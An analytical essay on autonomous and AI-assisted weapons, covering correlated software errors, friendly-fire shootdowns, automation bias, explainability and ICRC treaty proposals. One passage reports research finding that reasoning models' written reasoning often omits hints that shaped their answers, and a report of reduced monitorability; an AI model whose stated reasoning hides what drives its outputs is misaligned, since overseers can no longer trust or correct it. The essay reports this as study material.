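### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

Software engineers once hoped to get independence through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the majority outvotes any version that errs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of whether such programs fail independently.

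Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

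Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

One shared fault was in a check on whether three points lie in a straight line. When they do, the other two points seen from any one of them are either in the same direction (an angle of zero) or in opposite directions (180 degrees). More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the shared faults they studied, which involved programs from both universities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. In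 a follow-up paper, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent such faults.

The experiment used one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the method may be less reliable than we would expect if failures were independent, not that it was useless.

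AI coding agents have made it easy to repeat the experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents from five suppliers and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In the million cases that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

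Voting did reduce failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two good programs can outvote it. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on an average of about 416 cases each. No group failed on more than 419, which is almost exactly the number of cases on which programs in each language failed together. Voting seems to have removed the unusual mistakes but not the common one.

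### Whether AI models make different mistakes

Target-recognition models from two different companies may fail to catch each other's errors. The best evidence on this concerns language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

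Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also choose those more often than chance. The 60% therefore does not prove that the models share a hidden defect. But someone who relies on one model to check another is falsely reassured when both make the same mistake, whatever the cause.

More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported similar results. Among the 15 models it tested, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors. That is probably part of the explanation, but weak models can also outvote a strong one when their errors are independent.

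Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the effect of correlated failures more directly. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems, let groups of three or five solutions vote, and calculated how much voting would have improved the results if failures had been independent. The actual improvement was about 43% of that amount for groups of three and 44% for groups of five. It was below 30% when all the solutions came from the same model, so using different models did help.

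Models' forecasts also agree too much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, though that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

None of these tests involved recognising a target. The closest evidence is in *HiBug2* (2025), which tested four programs that detect cars and pedestrians in street scenes. The pictures were sorted into groups by shared features, and the tenth of the groups on which each program did worst overlapped by 86% on average. The paper suggests that some scenes are inherently difficult. For three programs that classified images instead, the overlap was only 31%. If a half-hidden figure is hard for any program to find in a camera image, running a second program on the same image adds little.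 A radar or heat sensor might detect the figure more easily.

### False missile alerts in 1979 and 1983

Nuclear warning systems use this kind of physical difference. American officers look for "dual phenomenology", meaning that two sensors relying on different physical effects have detected the same attack. Satellites detect the heat of rising rockets, and radars on the ground later detect the missiles in flight.

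In the false alert of November 1979, which began with data from a training tape, screens at several American command posts showed the same massive Soviet attack. Their agreement added no evidence that the attack was real, because they all received the false data from the same warning computers. Officers discovered the error by bypassing those computers and contacting the satellite and radar stations directly. None of the stations had detected a missile.

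On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the attack. The usual explanation of the error is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like rocket exhaust to the satellites' infrared sensors.

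Sunlit clouds do not produce the radar echo of a missile, so radar was a suitable second source. Radar can also give false alarms, as in 1960, when echoes from the rising moon triggered an attack warning at a new American radar in Greenland. And because ground radar cannot detect missiles below the horizon, it would have shown nothing for the first several minutes even if the attack had been real. Petrov therefore had to rely heavily on his idea of how the Americans would behave. That idea was independent of the satellites, since no fault in their sensors could affect it, but it could have been wrong, because five missiles might have been an accidental launch or the start of a larger attack.

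Confirmation takes time. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves time for a second sensor to detect it. But a low-flying cruise missile may hit a ship well under a minute after the ship first detects it.

### What failed aboard USS Gettysburg

Shortly before 2 a.m. on December 22, 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that had been attacking the ships that night. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

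The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. As TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes it, four sources that could have helped the cruiser recognise the jets had been working badly:

- The cruiser's IFF equipment had failed intermittently during the deployment, sometimes showing old data or not matching its replies to the right tracks.
- Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, had been unreliable for weeks.
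- The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the missiles were fired.
- An E-2D radar aircraft overhead was having problems with its own radar.

These sources were all impaired around the same time, but the public accounts do not attribute these problems to a single technical fault. A software problem affected IFF, a landing helicopter limited the ship's radar, and a separate aircraft had trouble with its equipment. The worst Link 16 outage of the evening had ended more than two hours before the shootdown (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*), although the investigation still listed a problem with position reports over Link 16 among the ship's deficiencies. The Navy later found the IFF fault across its surface ships, so another cruiser's IFF would have been a poor second source.

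IFF and Link 16 also share a weakness. Both identify an aircraft as friendly when a message arrives, so when either fails there may be no message. A crew that thinks both are working sees two missing messages as two independent signs that an aircraft is not friendly.

Silence in reply to a faulty IFF (identification friend or foe) system is weak evidence of an enemy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that working IFF equipment gets a reply from 99 out of 100 friendly aircraft and never from an enemy missile. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the equipment fails 30% of the time, silence is only about three times as likely from a missile. A crew that does not know about the failures will treat the silence as roughly thirty times stronger evidence than it is.

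A new watch took over on the Gettysburg while the jets were flying back, and its members did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). Some on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Seck reports that investigators blamed the "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The separate faults became dangerous together more because of this belief than because of any shared component.

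The investigation mentioned several pieces of information, still available at the time, that should have shown the aircraft were friendly. It concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given everything he could have known. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's own summary, lists as causes too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and sailors who did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. It does not mention the equipment, though a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system since the incident. Better-trained sailors might have noticed the contradictions, but a visible warning that IFF was unreliable would have given them a reason to look for them.

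### Three jets over Kuwait

Friendly fire shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, during Iranian drone and missile attacks. All the crew members parachuted to safety. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by NDTV, a US official said the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had mistakenly launched three missiles at the jets. But New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published three days after the shootdown, said most people suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery. Neither the US nor Kuwait appears to have published final findings.

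If the official was right, a human made the same mistake three times in quick succession, which is what critics fear machines will do. A former fighter pilot quoted by NDTV said that an air-defence pilot first sends an IFF challenge, and that an F-15E is hard to confuse with an Iranian aircraft. The Kuwaiti pilot may therefore have had good independent evidence available and either not checked it or misread it. It is also unclear whether the American jets' IFF was switched on. If a Patriot was responsible, the incident would look more like the shootdowns of 2003. Until the cause is established, the incident is poor evidence about whether people or machines are more dangerous.

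### Many inputs and one old record in Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon's inquiry is apparently still unpublished, but officials familiar with it have described it to Bloomberg, and Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises their account.

The officials say the military's main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite pictures had shown walls between the school and the neighbouring military compound by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures a year later. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a computer system separate from the targeting database.

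Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 data inputs, to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, which draws on the same reporting, says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

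These accounts are unpublished and come from officials who may want to shift the blame. If they are right, old data contributed to the deaths, and the number of inputs gave people unwarranted confidence. A platform can have 150 inputs and still depend on a single record for what a building is used for. If that record is wrong, reports that copy it will agree because they all repeat the same mistake. The analyst's note was independent evidence, but it never reached the database, so the error was not corrected. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which left little time for anyone to look for the note.

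### What to do when sources disagree

A two-source rule must also specify what happens when the sources conflict. Knight and Leveson describe two civilian systems that each compared the results of two separately written programs. In the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement disconnected the system that moved the wing flaps and slats, and the crew could land safely without it. On part of the Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red.

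Both systems had a safe state to fall back on, and so does a drone searching for enemy lorries, because it can hold fire. A ship that may be seconds from being hit has no safe state. Its commanders could require more than one source for tracks that are still far away or heading elsewhere, and allow fire on a single source only in the last seconds. That would give friendly aircraft some protection, though an aircraft returning to a nearby carrier may fly much the same path as an attacker.

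Trials can reveal some shared causes. With a joint false-alarm rate of 0.11%, 3,000 harmless tracks would produce at least one joint false alarm about 96% of the time, if the shared cause were as common in the trials as in war. Proving that the rate is as low as 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a joint false alarm, or four years at 20 a day. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the far lower failure rates that life-critical software needs. Engineers therefore also have to trace what each source depends on, including its power, clock, maps, training data and supplier, and remove the overlaps they find.

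An enemy will look for weaknesses the sensors still share. A decoy with a heater and a metal reflector could fool an infrared sensor and a radar at once, though having to fool both makes the enemy's job harder and more expensive.

The sources also have to provide evidence about the right question. Radar, infrared and a camera may all correctly show a man carrying a rifle without showing that he is walking over to surrender.

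## Understandable systems: what operators need to see

Several sources of evidence did little to help the crew of the Gettysburg, because they did not know which sources were working. A weapon also has to be understandable, meaning its operators can grasp its state, the reasons for its outputs and its limits in the time they have. A forty-page explanation of why the software classified a track as hostile might satisfy a court, but a crew with one minute to decide could not use it.

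### A simple model, an explanation or a better screen

Engineers can build a model simple enough for people to inspect. For example, a model might classify a track as hostile if it is flying faster than 400 knots, is descending towards the ship and has not answered an IFF challenge. An officer who reads that rule can see that it may misclassify a friendly jet returning to a nearby carrier with a broken transponder.

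Alternatively, engineers can keep a complex model and explain each answer afterwards. For image recognisers, the explanation is often a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that supposedly influenced the answer most. The map usually comes from a separate calculation, so it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

A good interface can help operators without explaining the model. It can show the weapon's current mode, the evidence behind each classification, the software's confidence level, and whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions.

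Which of these is useful depends on who is asking. An engineer looking for a fault has weeks and needs access to the model itself. A commander deciding whether to use the weapon over a town at night needs to know how often it errs at night and over towns. The operator has seconds and needs to see the weapon's mode and the evidence about one track. Giving him everything the engineer wants would probably just slow him down. An investigator needs a recording of what the sensors detected and what the screens showed.

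### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew believed

The Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 despite having correct data about it. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the event from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The airliner's route led towards the ship. The missiles hit the aircraft about seven minutes after radar first detected it.

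The tapes show a steady climb to 13,500 feet. They also show one IFF code throughout, in Mode III, which both airliners and military aircraft use.

The crew made its first mistake when a sailor checking IFF saw a momentary reply in a second code, Mode II, with a number that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. His device picked up replies from an area that he had to move by hand, and he had first set it on the airfield. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried a signal from a military aircraft there. The ship's main computer never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner, but the sailor announced an F-14, and someone else typed that label onto the track. The large screens then showed the sailor's guess beside the course and speed that the radar had measured.

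The captain and his senior officers were watching large screens that could not show altitude as it changed. Altitude appeared as a number on a small read-out at each console. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own read-out would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed these reports on without checking the read-out in front of him.

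Meanwhile, other crew members were radioing warnings to the aircraft that correctly gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. The climb is obvious when the figures are listed together, but the crew heard them one at a time over about three minutes, during a gun battle. One officer did notice the aircraft slowly rising and called out that it might be an airliner. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

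The display does not fully explain the crew's mistake. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening misread whatever does not fit. The crew expected an attack over the July 4 weekend and knew that F-14s had recently moved to that airfield. Aboard the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, some sailors thought the same track was an airliner. The captain of the Sides saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because of its path relative to his own ship.

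Senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last false report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. Investigators cannot resolve the disagreement from the tapes, because they could not extract what the captain and his closest advisers had called up on their consoles.

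These officers were judging their own armed forces and concluded that nobody aboard had been culpable, so their criticism of the equipment is more credible than their verdict on the crew. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, but he also wanted the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen and separating crucial information from the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the cruisers' displays would change as a result.

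Before the shootdown, Aegis gave the crew correct measurements, but they had to work out from these what the aircraft was. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its answer. The official record contradicts this, because Aegis had given the crew no such identification to reject.

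### Automation bias and the loss of vigilance

The crew of the Vincennes believed one another over their instruments. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crew did when they shot down the Tornado, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

Improving the machine can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more such errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A highly accurate aid gives people little reason to check it. If software is wrong once in 1,000 alerts and a crew sees ten alerts a day, the crew meets one error every 100 days on average. A soldier who carefully checks every alert can therefore go months without finding an error, and during that time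 will look no more competent than one who checks none.

Operators also lose vigilance, a related problem that concerns attention more than belief. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general asked how crews could be alert at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army asked Hawley to find an answer, and his was not encouraging. Watching a machine that almost never errs is hard mental work, and people do it badly. Operators who no longer do the task themselves notice trouble later, take longer to regain control, and gradually lose the skill they would need.

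Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode. He complains that an army can meet a requirement for human control with little more than a person sitting at the console. He is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be. Better displays cannot replace training, because a warning helps only an operator who is looking and knows how to respond.

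### An experiment with 9,000 people

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice about a military target. They recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten partly or fully obscured aircraft. After most of their answers, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" made a recommendation, and they could change their answers.

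How often people switched after AI advice depended on their background in AI, a measure combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little.

However, the 20%, 25% and 16% count every switch, including those that corrected an error, since the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants who had done badly during practice provide more useful evidence. As their AI background rose, the share of their switches that improved the answer went from about half to nearly 70%. The far end of the curve also depends on relatively few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86.

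Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the others. The estimate adjusts for AI background, practice scores, age and sex.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Nobody in either group had spent a night watching an empty radar screen, which is when Hawley expects people to fail.

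The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure looks doubtful. The paper says it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it lists 1,592 trials for the public, close to the 1,560 expected if it had counted every easy round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9). If it did count every such round, the figure may include people as rejecting advice that agreed with them.

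The more important result for designers is that cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. Soldiers may therefore respond sensibly to a label that describes how well a system has been tested. But in the experiment, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A false or outdated label on a real weapon could mislead the people who pay attention to it.

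### Do explanations show what the model did?

A heat map can highlight a tank's turret convincingly even if it is only picking out the most noticeable edges in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that depended on that learning should have changed completely. Some methods passed, but the maps from some popular ones hardly changed, so those maps could not have been explaining how the network recognised anything.

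Passing shows only that a map depends on the model, so an operator could still draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a map can show that a recogniser used the turret without showing whether it would also mistake a water tank on a lorry for a turret.

Experiments on whether explanations help people use an AI's advice have had mixed results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and they did no better than when they saw only its answer and stated confidence. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help. Here, explanations reduced blind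 acceptance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze.

Taken together, these findings indicate that people can catch a mistake if the explanation points them to something they can quickly verify. For example, a crew told that an aircraft is "hostile because it is descending" can check the altitude read-out, but "hostile because of its flight profile" gives them nothing to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that reaches much the same conclusion, favouring designs that make people engage with and verify the output. Romeo and Conti also warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. None of this research tested people in a combat centre, so the size of the effects there is unknown.

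Language models add a difficulty because they can write fluent reasons for whatever they recommend. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to follow. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, meaning that it is a less dependable guide to what the model is doing.

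An analyst who receives a target recommendation from such a model should therefore not treat the model's stated reasons as a record of how it reached the recommendation, but can still use them as a list of claims to check. If the model writes that a building is a barracks, the analyst needs to be able to open the photograph and see its date.

### Does an inspectable model have to be less accurate?

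Some engineers argue that understandable models lead to more deaths because they make more mistakes. If a neural network recognises ambulances better than any set of rules, insisting on rules means more ambulances come under fire.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the general claim that interpretable models are less accurate. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful measurements. In her best-known example, from criminal justice, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as a secret commercial program. People who can see how a model works also find errors in its data sooner, which can make the next version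 more accurate.

She is just as critical of explanations added afterwards. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the model in one case out of ten, and nobody knows which. An explanation could replace the model if it agreed every time.

Rudin's argument applies well to air defence, where software classifies tracks by speed, height, route and IFF reply. It is less convincing for a drone that has to identify targets from millions of pixels. Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with examples from training and show people the match. These have been almost as accurate as ordinary networks on tasks such as recognising bird species. But a military target may be hidden, unlike a bird in a clear photograph, and a soldier may not be able to tell why the network matched two grey patches.

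Where an inspectable model is less accurate than an opaque one, the better choice also depends on how many errors operators catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opaque recogniser is wrong about 2% of targets and an inspectable one about 3%. If operators catch half of the inspectable model's errors and only a tenth of the opaque model's, the errors that get through affect 1.5% of targets with the inspectable model and 1.8% with the opaque one, so the less accurate model does better. (This ignores correct answers that operators wrongly overrule.) If operators have no time to check anything, the rates stay at 3% and 2%, and the opaque model does better in the conditions where those rates were measured. An inspectable model might still help a commander avoid using the weapon in places where it would make more errors.

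### Designing for the time available

Operators should be able to see when sources disagree. On the Vincennes, a display could have shown that a sailor had entered the label "F-14" and that the main computer held no Mode II reply for that track. On the Gettysburg, a warning about the faulty IFF would also have had to stand out, because the crew might have stopped noticing one that stayed lit through the whole deployment.

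Engineers should calibrate the software's stated confidence, and the display should show when the calibration no longer holds. In thick smoke, for example, the screen could replace "95%" with "not tested in smoke", if the system can detect the smoke.

Operators should not have to remember which mode a weapon is in. In the F/A-18 shootdown, carrying out an order to get ready caused a launch because the system was in automatic mode. A better design would have warned operators of this before they carried out the order, and would have required a separate action to fire. Hawley criticises the Patriot's automatic mode for having few points at which operators can influence an engagement, and the separate firing action would have added one.

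Operators should also be able to question a classification, as Patriot crews now learn to do, and see what it was based on. For the Tornado, the explanation might have read "fits a broad missile profile; no IFF reply; no radar emissions detected," though the battery may not have been able to detect such emissions. The crew could then have asked what else fits that profile.

How much of this operators can use depends on the length of the engagement. The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. In that time, his adviser could have questioned the F-14 label, and an arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing would have taken only a glance to read. The Patriot crew had about a minute, perhaps enough to ask one question. A climbing arrow is useful in both cases because the computer compares altitude readings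 that people would otherwise have to compare in their heads.

In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper written at the US Naval War College, Montgomery (2019) imagines an American destroyer in the South China Sea with supersonic missiles less than five seconds away. The captain has set Aegis to wait for an operator's permission, but five seconds is too short for that, and the missiles hit the ship. Montgomery argues that crews will trust automatic weapons only if they can predict what the machine will do and trace how it decides.

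In an engagement that fast, people have to gain that understanding beforehand. The ship's captain had to choose the mode before any missile appeared, and to choose well he would have needed to know how Aegis in automatic mode would respond to a friendly jet or an airliner on the same path. A display can help again after the first shot if it shows what the weapon fired at clearly enough for someone to stop the second.

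## Limits on use, and what states have agreed

Besides choosing a weapon's mode, commanders can limit in advance what kinds of target it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. These limits reduce how often the weapon encounters something it could mistake for a target, and how much harm a mistake causes, but they don't make its software more accurate.

The average number of false engagements is roughly the number of harmless people or objects the weapon examines, multiplied by its chance of mistaking each one for a target. The total can't exceed the number of attacks the weapon can make.

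### A gun at sea and a drone over a town

Suppose two weapons each mistake one harmless thing in 200 for a target (the numbers in this example are invented). One is an anti-missile gun on a warship, which fires at small, very fast objects coming towards the ship. The crew puts it in automatic mode only when they expect an attack, and three friendly aircraft pass within its reach each time they do. On average, the gun would wrongly engage 3 × 0.005 = 0.015 aircraft per period in automatic mode, or about one in every 67 periods.

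The other weapon is a drone that searches four square kilometres of a town for enemy fighters on foot. With 500 civilians outdoors in each square kilometre, it examines 2,000 of them and makes 10 mistakes on average, more than 600 times as many as the gun at the same error rate. In practice the drone would probably also have a higher error rate, because a fighter can look just like a farmer, while an airliner doesn't look much like a missile. Fighters, unlike missiles, can also surrender.

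Limits on the drone's use can greatly reduce the number of mistakes it is expected to make. If its commander confines it to a tenth of the area, it examines 200 civilians and makes one mistake on average. If it carries two warheads, it can't make more than two wrongful strikes, however bad its software is. A time limit reduces the number of passers-by and keeps conditions close to those the commander checked, since a street that was empty at dawn may be full of children by eight.

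A cap on each weapon doesn't limit how much damage the whole force can do, so a commander also has to limit how many drones with the same software fly at the same time.

The limits do not all address the same risk:

| Limit | Opacity | Scale | Mercy and dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Keeps the software to objects that testers tried | Leaves fewer things to mistake | Helps only if people are not a permitted type |
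| Area and duration | Keep the weapon in conditions its commander knows | Reduce the number of encounters | Do little |
| Number of attacks | Does nothing | Caps the harm | Does nothing |
| Human approval | Helps if the person has other evidence | Can stop a mistake from recurring | Helps if the person has time to consider the target |
| A working means to stop | Makes up for some lack of foresight | Ends a run of errors | Leaves room for a change of mind |

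Human approval is hardest to arrange for the gun, which would often fire too late if it waited. The drone can usually wait, since a fighter walking through a town will rarely kill anyone in the next ten seconds. Requiring approval therefore hinders the military least where it protects the most people, unless the enemy is jamming the drone's radio link.

Jamming also blocks stop commands. One answer is to make a drone's permission to fire expire unless a fresh signal renews it. If the drone needs that signal every ten minutes and can fire once every five, it can take about two more shots after losing contact. But an enemy can then disarm the whole force by jamming the signal for long enough. A boundary on a map has a similar weakness, because a drone that misjudges its own position will also misjudge where the boundary is.

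### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps people caught up in fighting, wants binding rules that make some of these choices mandatory. The rules would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest.

The first prohibition responds to opacity. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Under this rule, users must be able to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects, but they need not be able to explain its software. A drone with an unreadable neural network might pass if it had 20 minutes of fuel and flew over an empty stretch of sea, while a weapon with simple written rules might fail if it roamed for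 a day among vehicles nobody had foreseen. This seems the right test, since explainable rules did not save the Tornado, but it leaves open how predictable a weapon must be.

The second prohibition responds to concerns about dignity. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. Under this ban, nobody would die because a sensor had matched them to a pattern for human beings. The ban would not protect the crew of a tank, so it is incomplete if dignity requires individual consideration.

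The working paper argues for the ban mostly on practical grounds. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to get hold of them. Someone who rejects the philosophical argument about dignity can therefore still support the ban. The ban would also preserve the chance of mercy, because only a person could decide to attack somebody on foot.

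For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to allow only targets that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian object can become a military target through its use and stop being one before the strike. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians.

This restriction would put some armies at a disadvantage. A militia that moves in pickup trucks owns very little that is military by nature, so an army fighting it could hardly use autonomous weapons, while the militia could use them against any of the army's tanks. The army could still attack the trucks if a person chose each target.

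### The case that existing law is enough

Opponents of new rules point out that the law of war already covers every weapon. Distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to whoever launches a drone, whatever software it runs. Russia took this position at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions, said that autonomy could significantly reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Russia has an interest in avoiding new rules, since Ukraine says Russia already fields a drone that performs every step up to the strike by itself.

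The United States set out the humanitarian case most fully in a 2018 working paper for the same United Nations talks. Its examples included munitions that disarm themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of nearby civilians, and automated targeting that strikes military objectives more accurately. It added that a machine can reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence.

The ICRC's rules would still allow most of these benefits. Nobody proposes banning a shell that disarms itself or a program that warns of a school. The disagreement is over automated attacks on people and on objects such as trucks. For these attacks, the American argument depends on the machines being more accurate than soldiers under the same conditions, and trials that could show this are difficult to run and rarely public. If the machines were more accurate, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths,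 as in the invented example, where it led to 60.

The argument that existing law is enough works better against a ban on unpredictable weapons than against a ban on using automated weapons to target people. The law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, and the ICRC itself describes a draft ban on unpredictable weapons as putting that rule into practice, so states that make this argument would give up little by accepting the ban. A ban on targeting people would be new law, because soldiers may lawfully attack enemy soldiers.

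General rules also leave a gap when a weapon is opaque. A commander who sends it into smoke, unaware that it was hardly tested in smoke, may have made an honest mistake and broken no rule. Specific rules, such as requiring testers to record the test conditions or limiting a search to one hour, would make it much clearer whether someone had failed in a duty. But a fixed limit that suits a town may be absurd at sea, which is one reason states resist writing numbers into a treaty.

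### What the expert group agreed in September

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a set of "elements" for a future instrument by consensus, without saying whether that instrument should be binding.

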